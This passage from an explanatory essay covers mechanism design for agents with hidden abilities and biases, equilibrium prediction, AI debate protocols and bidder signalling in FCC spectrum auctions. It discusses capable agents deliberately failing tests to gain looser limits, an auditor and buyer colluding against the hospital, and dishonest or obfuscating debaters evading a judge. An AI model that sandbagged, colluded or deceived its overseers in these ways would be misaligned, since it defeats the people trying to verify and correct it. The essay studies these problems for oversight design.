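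The employer can achieve this by giving the senior post only to those who claim to be strong. Average candidates will then claim to be strong, which weak ones can't do. But the rule works only because the average candidates lie. If the employer wanted honest reports, it would have to give the post to anyone who claimed to be average, and weak candidates would then claim to be average.

The problem is that weak candidates can pass for average and average ones for strong, but weak ones can't pass for strong. Green and Laffont found that the revelation principle holds for every goal the designer might have only when the possible lies have no such gaps. Where it fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every large case. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves this even for problems with two outcomes and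 agents who all want the same thing.

Strausz shows that the principle holds again if the mechanism can also specify what evidence to present. The employer could let a candidate admit to being average, then require the proof of strength that average candidates can produce. Bergemann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an abler agent can pass every test that a less able one can, so if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C.

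### Honest reports and obedient actions

When there are no gaps, Bergemann and colleagues recover a revelation principle for agents that act. In the direct mechanism, the agent reports its type, the designer recommends a plan that type could carry out, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and following the plan. The proof uses the same clerk as before, who now also passes on the plan that the reported type would have followed.

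The designer has to rule out lying and disobedience together, because an agent that gains nothing from either one alone might gain from combining them. Suppose a company hires a programmer who may be a beginner or an expert. Both can edit web pages, but only an expert can repair the security system or alter the payment system. An expert would privately gain 4 from altering the payment system and has no preference between the other two jobs.

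The company pays a self-declared expert 5 to repair the security system and bars them from the payment system. It pays a self-declared beginner 3 to edit pages, and doesn't bar them from the payment system because a beginner couldn't alter it. An honest, obedient expert earns 5. An expert who poses as a beginner and only edits pages earns 3, but one who also alters the payment system gains another 4, for a total of 7.

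The company can fix this by also barring self-declared beginners from the payment system. Real beginners lose nothing, and the expert no longer gains by lying. In general, a designer can safely forbid anything that an agent of the reported type has no reason to do.

### When rewards can support a plan

Once the designer has a plan for each type, they need to know whether any rewards would make the agent follow it. The railway's problem is the simplest case. With the business traveller in first class and the tourist in standard, they value their tickets at 100 + 40 = 140 in total. If they swap, the total is 60 + 50 = 110. Suitable fares exist exactly when swapping would not raise the total. The fares don't affect this comparison because the travellers pay the same two fares either way.

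With three or more types, comparing pairs is not enough. Suppose a shop wants customers of types 1, 2 and 3 to buy items A, B and C respectively. Customer 1 would pay 1 more for B than for A, customer 2 would pay 1 more for C than for B, and customer 3 would pay 1 more for A than for C. Each would pay 2 less for the remaining item than for their own. If any two customers swapped items, one would gain 1 and the other would lose 2, so every pair passes the test. But no prices lead all three to buy the intended items, because B would have to cost at least 1 more than A, C at least 1 more than B, and A at least 1 more than C.

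In 1987 Jean-Charles Rochet showed that prices or rewards can support a plan exactly when no group of types could raise the total value by passing their outcomes round in a circle. Economists call this general condition cyclical monotonicity.

Bergemann and colleagues need this condition twice, because their agent reports, learns something and then acts.

- **Obedience.** Take one type that has reported honestly. The plan gives it an action for each thing it might learn. Passing those actions round in a circle must not raise the agent's total payoff.
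- **Honesty.** Each report now leads to a whole schedule of rewards, and passing these schedules round among the types must not raise the total either. A schedule's value to an agent that lied to get it depends on the best actions that agent can take, which may differ from those the designer intended. Only circles in which each type can pass for the next one count.

That last restriction gives the designer a lot of power. If an able agent can pass for a weak one but not the reverse, the two types form no circle, and the designer can always pay the able agent enough to be honest. Suppose business travellers carry a company card, which they can hide but tourists can't obtain. The railway could then put the tourist in first class and the business traveller in standard, which it couldn't do with fares alone. It could sell first-class tickets to anyone for 49 and standard tickets only to cardholders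 for 8. The business traveller gains 52 by showing the card and buying a standard ticket, and 51 by hiding it and buying first class. The tourist can buy only the first-class ticket, and gains 1.

A computer can quickly check whether rewards exist for one plan, because the conditions reduce to linear inequalities. Finding the best of all possible plans is much harder.

### Spending limits

Sometimes the designer can't pay the agent to be honest and can only permit or forbid actions. Bergemann and colleagues work through an example that fits a hospital and its purchasing officer. The right amount to spend on new equipment is θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. The officer learns θ, but the hospital does not. The hospital's loss is the squared difference between what the officer spends and θ. The officer always wants to spend θ plus a bias, *b*. The largest purchase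 the officer can arrange is *c*.

The hospital sets a spending limit *m*. If *c* doesn't constrain the buyer, the limit begins to bind when θ reaches *m* − *b*, where the buyer spends *b* too much. As θ rises further, the excess shrinks and becomes a shortfall, which reaches 1 − *m* when θ is 1. A slightly higher limit raises spending by the same amount in all these cases, so it helps if the average error is a shortfall and hurts if it is an excess. The average error is zero when *b* = 1 − *m*, so the best limit is 1 − *b*. Since the buyer can't spend more than *c*, the best limit overall is the smaller of *c* and 1 − *b*.

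Suppose the buyer is equally likely to be either type in each case below, and the hospital can test ability but can't observe bias.

| | Ability *c* | Bias *b* | Ideal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1: abler buyer** | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Case 1: less able buyer** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Case 2: abler buyer** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Case 2: less able buyer** | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In case 2 the hospital can use the ideal limits. The abler buyer has no reason to do badly on the test, since that would lower their limit from 0.9 to 0.6. The less able buyer would prefer a limit of 0.9 but can't score high enough to get it.

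In case 1 the more capable buyer will do badly on the test on purpose, because a low score raises its limit from 0.6 to 0.8. The ideal limits would give the hospital an average loss of 0.042 if both buyers were honest, but the loss is 0.049 when the more capable buyer does badly on purpose. The hospital would do better to ignore the test and give every buyer a limit of about 0.71, for an average loss of 0.047.

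The hospital could solve the problem by offering a bonus for a high score. If the bonus were worth 0.1 to the buyer, the more capable buyer would accept the limit of 0.6, and the less capable buyer could not earn the bonus.

Bergemann and colleagues extend the example to a continuous range of abilities, where each level of ability has its own known bias. Buyers take the test honestly if and only if the limit never falls as the score rises. If bias falls with ability, the ideal limits meet this condition, and the hospital does as well as if it could observe everything. If bias rises with ability, tying limits to scores can do no better than setting one common limit. When that common limit binds, the square of its distance below 1 equals the average squared bias of the buyers able to exceed it.

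Bias may also rise with ability and then fall, so that buyers of moderate ability are the most biased. The hospital then gives a group of them the same limit and allows the most able buyers more, because their scores prove they don't belong to that group. An upper limit is not always the best possible restriction, but it came close in the paper's simulations.

The hospital has to know how bias varies with ability. If it mistook case 1 for case 2, it would reward high scores with a limit of 0.9, and its loss from an able buyer with a bias of 0.4 would be 0.102 instead of 0.075.

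### When only the bias is hidden

Suppose every buyer is fully able, so any buyer can pass for any other. The hospital could offer a menu of permitted amounts and let the buyer choose, but the more biased buyers would choose the looser limits, and the hospital wants them to have the tighter ones. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a single limit is at least as good as any such menu, as long as no possible bias exceeds the limit. The best limit is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias.

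This means that, under the best limit, the hospital can lose less with a buyer whose bias is uncertain than with one whose bias it knows, even if the average bias is the same. Its loss is 0.075 if the bias is certainly 0.4, but 0.073 if the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5. The limit restrains the more biased buyer, and the less biased one makes good use of the freedom that remains. Without any limit, the uncertain buyer would be worse, with a loss of 0.17 against 0.16.

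Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean a narrow spread of possible biases, and conclude that more of it can hurt the designer. But they are comparing two different sets of possible buyers. Learning about a given agent still helps. If the hospital could find out whether its buyer's bias was 0.3 or 0.5, the average loss would fall to 0.069.

Rewards can't fully solve this problem either. If the hospital knew the bias, it could charge the buyer 2*b* for every million spent, and the buyer would then spend exactly θ. But suppose the bias is either 0.1 or 0.3 and the hospital asks which. A buyer who lies can still spend θ and be as well off as if it had told the truth, apart from the difference in charges. It can do even better by adjusting the amount, because the charge no longer matches its bias. So whichever type expects to pay at least as much as the other will lie, even if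 the hospital adds fixed bonuses. The hospital needs another source of information about the bias.

### Two agents with linked rewards

The other source can be a second agent. Suppose the hospital has two sites with the same needs and a buyer at each. Both buyers see θ. One wants to overspend by exactly as much as the other wants to underspend. The buyers know the size of these biases, but the hospital knows only that they are opposite.

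The hospital charges each buyer *k* times the square of the gap between what the two spend. Without the charge, buyers with biases of 0.2 and −0.2 would spend θ + 0.2 and θ − 0.2. The charge gives each a reason to move towards the other, and in equilibrium their errors shrink to 0.2/(1 + 2*k*). With *k* = 4.5, they spend θ + 0.02 and θ − 0.02. The hospital can make the errors as small as it likes by raising *k*, and for each *k* there is only one Nash equilibrium.

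Bergemann and colleagues prove this for any known relation in which a higher bias for one agent means a lower bias for the other, as long as an unbiased agent always has an unbiased partner. The gap between the two actions shows the gap between the biases, and together with the known relation, this determines both biases. The rewards, which are more complicated in the general case, cancel each bias.

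The result depends heavily on the relation being correct. If the second buyer's bias were 0 instead of −0.2, the same charge would lead the buyers to spend θ + 0.11 and θ + 0.09. Both amounts would be about 0.1 too high, because the charge brings the buyers' spending closer together but leaves their average error equal to their average bias. According to the paper, how to handle biases that can vary independently is an open problem.

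### An overseer who is also biased

The hospital could also ask an auditor who can't judge what equipment is needed but can tell how extravagant the buyer is. The auditor is biased too and wants spending to be 0.1 above θ. Suppose the buyer's bias is either 0 or 0.3. The hospital's loss depends on how much power it gives the auditor.

| What the auditor may do | Hospital's loss, buyer's bias 0 | Hospital's loss, buyer's bias 0.3 |
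|---|---|---|
| Let the buyer decide, or impose spending of 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which amounts to permit | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the buyer's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

An auditor who controls the rewards can make the buyer spend exactly θ + 0.1, which greatly improves the outcome if the buyer is extravagant but worsens it if the buyer is unbiased. The hospital should therefore allow only approval or rejection if the chance of an extravagant buyer is below about 9%, control over the permitted amounts if it is between about 9% and 12%, and full control of rewards if it is above about 12%.

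Bergemann and colleagues then find a menu of rewards from which even a biased auditor will choose the one the hospital wants. The menu has one contract for each possible bias of the buyer. The contract for a bias of *x* charges the buyer 2*x* per million for spending between 0 and 1 million. It also allows two absurd choices, such as spending 1.8 million or selling equipment worth 0.8 million, and forbids everything else. The buyer finds the rewards for the absurd choices tempting only when the charge leaves them wanting to spend more than 1 million or less than nothing.

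If the buyer's bias is 0.3 and the auditor chooses the contract for 0.3, the charge cancels the bias and the buyer spends θ. The auditor would prefer θ + 0.1, and might try to get it by choosing the contract for 0.2, which leaves the buyer with a bias of 0.1. This works while θ is below 0.9. Above that, the buyer wants to spend more than 1 million and so spends 1.8 million. The auditor's average loss would rise from 0.01 to 0.056, so the auditor chooses the contract for 0.3.

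The hospital only needs to know a bound on the auditor's bias. If the bias is at most 0.1 in either direction, the high absurd amount has to be above about 1.56 million. The outcome is also unique, because the auditor has one best contract and the buyer almost always has one best amount.

The menu's weakness is that it punishes mistakes as harshly as lies. If an honest auditor estimated the buyer's bias at 0.25 when it was really 0.3, the buyer would spend 1.8 million one time in twenty. The hospital's average loss would be 0.036, compared with about 0.002 without the absurd amounts in the contracts.

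A private deal between the auditor and the buyer would also defeat it. The auditor could choose the contract for 0.2 in return for the buyer's promise never to spend 1.8 million. The auditor would nearly always get θ + 0.1, the buyer would pay lower charges and keep some of the extra spending, and only the hospital would lose.

### Free rewards and the bad equilibria they leave

The hospital's losses do not include the cost of rewards. Bergemann and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for AI systems, where a reward can be a number used in training and need not cost money. It is much less reasonable for people. Carroll's landowner, for example, has a problem to solve only because paying the farmer costs money.

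The paper's broadest result relies on rewards that are free and unlimited. If there are several agents, and each type has different beliefs about the others' types, the designer can give them an incentive to follow any plan they can carry out. The designer scores each agent's report by how well the beliefs of the type it reports predict the other agents' reports. As with the side bets in Cremer and McLean's auction, the designer must know exactly what each type believes.

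Even then, the result is only partial implementation. In an example adapted from the paper, two engineers inspect a new bridge, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Neither finds a fault if it is safe, and exactly one does if it is unsafe. Both want the bridge to open whether or not it is safe, but the town will open it only if neither reports a fault. The town offsets their wish to see it open and pays them according to this table.

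| An engineer's score | The other reports no fault | The other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports no fault** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Reports a fault** | 1 | −1 |

An engineer who finds no fault thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other found none either. Honesty scores 5/9 on average, and lying scores 1/3. An engineer who finds a fault knows that the other has not, so honesty scores 1 and lying scores 7/9. Each engineer therefore reports truthfully if they expect the other to.

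Now suppose one engineer always reports a fault and the other never does, whatever they find. Changing strategy alone would lower the first engineer's score from 1 to 7/9 and the second's from 1/9 to −1. So this is an equilibrium too, and the bridge stays closed even when it is safe. Bergemann and colleagues leave removing such equilibria and deterring collusion to future work.

### Aims that change over time

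All these results treat the agent's preferences as fixed. The rewards add to what the agent already wants, and a charge of 2*b* offsets the buyer's extravagance without reducing it. If rewards also change what an agent wants, as training may do, the designer would need to predict that change before choosing the rewards.

The model also covers a single encounter, under rules the designer promises to keep. *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, from the economics newsletter Knowledge Problem, objects that a good system should correct itself when its designer turns out to be wrong. Its example is electricity markets in which household devices submit bids and the price adjusts every few minutes.

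However, revising the rules can give an agent a new reason to hide its ability. In case 2, an able buyer shows their ability because it brings a higher limit. If the buyer expected the hospital to respond to a high score with heavier duties next year, they might prefer to fail the test. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to repeated dealings with agents whose private information changes, where future permissions serve as rewards or punishments for present behaviour. In one case that Tian solves in full, the distortions caused by the agent's initial private information fade over time, but those caused by its hidden actions may not.

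## When does equilibrium fail to predict what capable players do?

The hospital's two linked buyers spend close to the right amount only if each correctly expects what the other will spend. Every Nash equilibrium depends on players having correct expectations about each other. A capable player may be good at finding the best reply to what it expects others to do, but its expectations can still be wrong.

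Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would need to know to be in equilibrium. If they are rational and each knows what the others have chosen, they are in equilibrium by definition. Usually a player has only a conjecture, the probabilities it gives to the others' possible choices. With two players, Rowena and Colin, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows the other's conjecture and knows that the other is rational. Suppose Colin thinks Rowena might choose some action. He knows what she expects of him and that she will choose a best reply to it, so that action must be a best reply. The same holds for every action Rowena thinks Colin might choose, so the two conjectures form an equilibrium.

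Few people know exactly what others expect them to do. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a car buyer could, if the buyer knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain.

With three or more players, guaranteeing equilibrium requires much stronger assumptions. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A bystander can take a payment of 2 or place a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so the bet is worth 1.5 and the bystander takes the 2. But the bystander may have information suggesting that the coins will match three times in four, though each coin is still equally likely to show heads or tails. The bet is then worth 2.25, so the bystander bets. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case like this in which all three players are rational, all know it, and each knows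 the others' conjectures. To guarantee equilibrium, the conjectures must be common knowledge, and the players must have started from the same probabilities. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* finds such justifications of Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, partly because of that last assumption.

### What rationality alone rules out

A forecaster who assumes only that the players are rational, and that this is common knowledge, can still rule out some strategies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives the following game, with Ann's payoff first in each cell.

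| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: middle** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Ann: bottom** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

1. Left pays Bob more than right whatever Ann does, so a rational Bob never chooses right.
2. Ann would choose bottom only if she thought Bob might choose right. If she knows he is rational, top and middle are both better.
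3. The elimination stops here. Top is best for Ann if she expects left, and middle is best if she expects centre. Bob has a similar reason for each of his two remaining choices.

Four combinations remain, and only two of them, top-left and middle-centre, are equilibria. Ann might choose top because she expects Bob to choose left, while Bob chooses centre because he expects Ann to choose middle. Each then gets 1 instead of 3. Neither has reasoned badly, and a cleverer Ann could get the same result.

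Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently developed the concept of rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief that the other players will use only strategies that are themselves best replies to some such belief, and so on without end. In two-player games, these are exactly the strategies that survive repeated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

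Bernheim argued that rationality alone cannot exclude any rationalizable strategy, so a forecaster who predicts equilibrium is adding a hypothesis about psychology. Players may even prefer to avoid equilibrium. In one of Bernheim's games, the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If both players instead try to outguess each other with two of their other strategies, and each is equally likely to succeed, they average 3.5 each.

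### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Even when elimination leaves a single strategy, capable players may have good reason not to use it. Suppose everyone in a room names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. That target can't be above 66.7, so a higher guess is never better than 66.7 and is sometimes worse. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target can't be above 44.4. Repeating the argument leaves only 0, which is also the only Nash equilibrium.

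Level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps of reasoning. Level-0 players choose without thinking about the others, and their choices average 50. Level-1 players give the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players to level-1 players, and so on.

| Steps of reasoning | Highest guess that survives elimination | Level-k guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 22.2 |
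| 3 | 29.6 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, tried this game on 67 people in four classroom sessions. Each group of 15 to 18 played four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) per round. In the first round the average guess was 36.7, and nobody chose 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning.

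The best guess was about 24.5, two-thirds of the 36.7 average. Anyone who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost. By the fourth round, half the players in each session were guessing below about 10, but 0 had still never been the best guess. The most common choice stayed about two steps of reasoning below the previous round's average, so the players didn't seem to be reasoning more deeply. Nagel thinks they were correcting their errors from the round before.

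A capable player's best guess therefore depends on how the other players will guess. Suppose half of a large group guess like Nagel's first-round players, who averaged 36.7, and the rest are perfect reasoners who know this. If the perfect reasoners all guess *g*, then *g* must be two-thirds of the average of 36.7 and *g*, which makes it about 18. Even if nine players in ten are perfect reasoners, they should guess about 6. They should guess 0 only if they are sure everyone else will too.

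People also stop after a few steps of reasoning in a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed in 2012 to measure how many steps people take. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. A level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, and so on. In equilibrium, players randomize, and half the time they ask for 15 or 16, which are the requests of level-5 and level-4 players. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), Arad and Rubinstein concluded that their participants were a mix of level-0 to level-3 players and people who chose at random.

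### Games in which equilibrium play is safe

In two-player games of pure conflict, a player can rely on equilibrium without knowing anything about the opponent. Suppose Rowena wins if two coins match and Colin wins if they differ. If Rowena tosses her coin fairly, she wins half the time on average, even if Colin is far more capable and knows her strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this kind has a value, which is an average payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding.

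Rowena may still do better by leaving equilibrium. If Colin shows heads 70% of the time, she can win 70% of the time by always showing heads, but Colin could then beat her by switching to tails. A forecaster can't be sure whether a capable Rowena will take that risk or stay at equilibrium, but can predict that she will win at least about half the time over many rounds, since she would not knowingly accept less than she can guarantee.

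The guessing game is also a game of pure conflict, because the players compete for a fixed prize, but the guarantee doesn't extend to three or more players. With two players, 0 is a safe guess because if the other player guesses *x*, the target is *x*/3, which is closer to 0 than to *x*.

### Too many equilibria, and no quick way to find one

Even a forecaster who is sure the players will reach an equilibrium may not know which one. Bernheim recalls Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two locals will probably both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. But if a local has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habits, neither has an obvious choice.

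Repetition can add many more equilibria. Suppose the two petrol stations from the start set their prices every day, with no known last day. Both owners charge the high price and earn 6 a day, and each plans to charge the low price forever if the other undercuts. An owner who undercuts earns 8 once and 3 a day after that. Undercutting isn't worthwhile if the owner values tomorrow's profit at 40% or more of today's, so high prices every day are an equilibrium. Low prices every day are also an equilibrium. If the owners are patient enough, there is another in which A undercuts on alternate days and B doesn't retaliate, which gives A an average of 7 a day and B 3.5.

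Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, any achievable average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Station A's average profit could therefore be anything from 3 to just under 7.2. Even a forecaster who knew the whole payoff table and that both owners were perfectly rational could not narrow that range.

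Finding even one equilibrium can also be hard. John Nash proved that every finite game has one if players can choose at random, but the proof gives no quick way to find it. In 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding an equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every large case. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to games with two players. Two-player games of pure conflict are again an exception, since standard methods solve them quickly.

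These results concern the hardest games, and many real games may be easy to solve. But a forecaster can't assume that capable players will have found an equilibrium just because one exists. More capable players can analyse larger games, but if they also have more options, their games are larger too.

### Language models in the laboratory

Researchers now run these games with language models. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), larger models start with lower numbers in the guessing game. Past a certain size, their reasoning moves towards the equilibrium and away from what people do. The paper also covers a game where players choose how much to contribute to a common fund. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, but people typically start by giving about half of what they have. In repeated games, a model keeps to the same level of reasoning.

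A lower opening guess can be worse play. A model that guessed 2 in the first round of Nagel's experiment would have lost, but the same guess might do well against copies of the model. To predict what a model that plays well will guess, a forecaster has to know who the model thinks it is playing against.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the earlier models it tested guessed lower than people do and changed their guesses when the description of the other players changed. But they did not reliably choose 0 in the two-player version, where no other guess can do better.

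GPT-4, a model from 2023, also had trouble coordinating in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues, 2025). It played a game in which both players wanted to make the same choice but preferred different ones. When its partner alternated between the two, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. It could predict the alternation when asked, and it coordinated better when it had to predict its partner's choice before making its own. These models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are poor evidence about what current ones would do.

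### Rules that ask less of the players

A designer who doubts that agents will reach equilibrium can plan for limited reasoning instead. In 2019 Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano studied which goals a designer can achieve with level-k agents if the mechanism has to work for any mixture of levels. They found that these goals are close to the ones achievable in equilibrium. A level-2 agent expects the others to behave as level-1 agents, and it could get the outcomes meant for another type by copying a level-2 agent of that type. The mechanism works only if agents never gain by doing this, which is the ordinary condition for truthful reporting to be an equilibrium. Level-k reasoning can therefore greatly change the forecast for a particular game without much changing what designers can achieve.

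In 2017, Shengwu Li introduced the term "obviously strategy-proof" for mechanisms whose best strategy is easy to recognise. Ferraioli and Ventre (2024) explain in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* that, from the point where honesty and another strategy first differ, the worst result of being honest must be at least as good as the best result of the other strategy.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test. If an object is worth 100 to a bidder, an honest bid of 100 may lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 120 may win at a price of 10 and earn 90. Bidding honestly is still a dominant strategy, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids separately for each possible rival bid.

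An auctioneer could instead raise the price until only one bidder remains. At a price of 60, a bidder who values the item at 100 earns nothing by leaving, and can't do worse by staying with a plan to leave at 100. Above 100, staying can't earn more than leaving. At every price, then, the worst outcome of bidding honestly is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. In Li's experiments, people departed from the dominant strategy less often in the rising auction than in the sealed one.

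The test assumes that agents can plan all their own later moves. If White can force a win in chess, White's winning strategy is obviously dominant by this definition, although nobody would find it obvious. Ferraioli and Ventre therefore study agents that plan only a fixed number of moves ahead and assume the worst about what they will do afterwards. For a broad class of allocation problems, they find a threshold of planning below which some problems have no worst-case guarantee at all, rather than a guarantee that gradually weakens as agents plan fewer moves ahead.

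Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, allow agents to use beliefs, but only about what the others want and whether they are rational. Suppose an object is worth 30 to the seller and 50 to the buyer. If the designer fixes the price at 60, both have a dominant strategy, but the buyer refuses and they miss a gain of 20. The designer could instead let the seller lower the price from 60. The buyer then accepts any price below 50. To choose well, the seller has to estimate the buyer's value, but doesn't need to know what the buyer believes about the seller. If both named prices at the same time, each would need higher-order beliefs, as bidders in a first-price auction do.

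The same approach gives the designer of a voting procedure more options. One voter could choose two candidates from a longer list, and the others could then decide between them by majority. The first voter has to estimate how the others will vote, but everyone else can vote for the candidate they prefer. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that not every voter can have a dominant strategy here, but the procedure is still strategically simple.

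### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to get correct answers from AI systems that know more than the person asking. Two systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so debate is one of the games in which equilibrium play is safe.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system defends each step of the function, and the dispute narrows until it is only about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can check this without understanding the rest of the program.

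An argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false claim, which an honest opponent can challenge. If each challenge halves the part in dispute, about twenty challenges reduce a million-step argument to a single step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, with the best possible play on both sides, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions a single adviser could settle by giving the same judge a proof.

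The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a 600-digit number is prime, and supports this with a thousand claims that each rule out factors in a different range. The opponent can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but neither debater can find its factors. So the opponent knows that one of the claims is false, but not which one. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes reported that such obfuscated arguments had emerged naturally in debate experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that these arguments let a dishonest debater force a draw in earlier versions of debate.

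Brown-Cohen and two colleagues had avoided the problem in 2024 by making debaters write out their whole argument, which gave up much of the advantage of debate. In the newer version, one debater, Alice, makes the claims and the other, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Bob could give each of the thousand claims a 99.9% chance of being true, so he would expect one to be false, which fits the number not being prime. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so on average she can't improve on his probabilities, and she loses.

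Bob could use the same probabilities against a true argument. If the number were prime, each would be wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice wins if she has one. They also prove that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average with a comparable amount of computation, whether or not her argument is stable. When no stable argument exists, the judge may reject a true answer, which is usually a safer mistake than accepting a false one. The original proof relied on a faulty definition of stability, and three researchers who later joined the paper corrected it.

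Both debate theorems describe play at equilibrium. The safety case for debate also assumes that training will bring the systems close to that equilibrium, and a theorem about the rules can't prove that it will.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) shows that adding debaters can change the equilibrium completely. In its model, the debaters all know the truth and take turns choosing between two answers. Each wants the judge to pick its own answer and shares the credit with any others who gave it, but also slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. The judge accepts a unanimous answer and otherwise follows the majority. The truth is slightly easier to support, so it wins ties.

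With two debaters, both tell the truth. If the first lies, the second can win alone by telling the truth, and if the first tells the truth, the second would lose the tie by lying. With three debaters, all of them lie. If the first two disagree, the third can win with either answer, so it chooses the false one, which it prefers. This means that if the first lies, the second would lose by telling the truth. If the first tells the truth, the second does better by lying, because it then shares the credit with one other debater instead of two. The first can see that it would lose by telling the truth, so it lies too.

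Sornwanee proves the same pattern for every even and odd number of debaters, provided these preferences and advantages are small. The pattern reverses if the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right and the false answer is slightly easier to support.

The argument also requires the second debater to keep trusting the theory's predictions after seeing the first debater violate them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, game theorists disagree about whether common knowledge of rationality justifies that trust, because a player who has made one unexpected move may make another. Still, in this model, a designer who trusted the equilibrium and added a third debater as a precaution would get three lies instead of two honest answers.

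## How have participants beaten rules written by experts?

Rules can also fail because participants have moves or motives that the theory left out. Radio spectrum auctions are a good test of this, because leading economists advised governments on them and the bidders clearly wanted useful licences at low prices.

### Messages in the last three digits

Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets. In each round, firms could raise the bid on any licence, and the FCC then published every bid with the bidder's name. Bidding stayed open on all licences until a round passed with no new bids. The FCC expected firms to learn from each other's bids and switch between licences as prices changed, so that each licence would go to a firm that valued it highly, at a competitive price.

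Firms bid in whole dollars, and bids often ran to hundreds of thousands, so the choice of the last three digits barely affected the price. Each market also had a number of up to three digits. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) shows how some firms used this to send messages. USWest and McLeod were both bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the top bid of $287,000 since round 24. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that USWest was retaliating over Rochester, and it had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another market where McLeod was ahead. McLeod then gave up Rochester.

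The digits made the message clearer, but firms could send it without them. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, when NorthCoast suddenly bid for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for a hundred rounds. NextWave paid $256,000 more than its earlier bid to recover Harrisburg, and NorthCoast won Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of this kind. In 19 of them, the firm that retaliated won the licence it wanted within five rounds. Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 licences, or about 40% of the spectrum, weighted by the population it covered. On the two blocks of spectrum open to firms of any size, these six paid $2.52 per resident, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

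Part of that gap comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16, while the other non-signallers averaged $3.58. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz estimate average prices of $3.06 for the signallers and $4.41 for the rest. The six signallers may also have been better bidders in other ways.

The licences that firms won by retaliating were not especially cheap. Cramton and Schwartz estimate the direct loss on them at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They think the real loss may have been much larger, because a firm retaliates only when a rival is already pushing up the price, and it never has to carry out a threat that works. This is a good argument, but it also means nobody can calculate the full loss from the record of bids.

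### Why bidders would rather share

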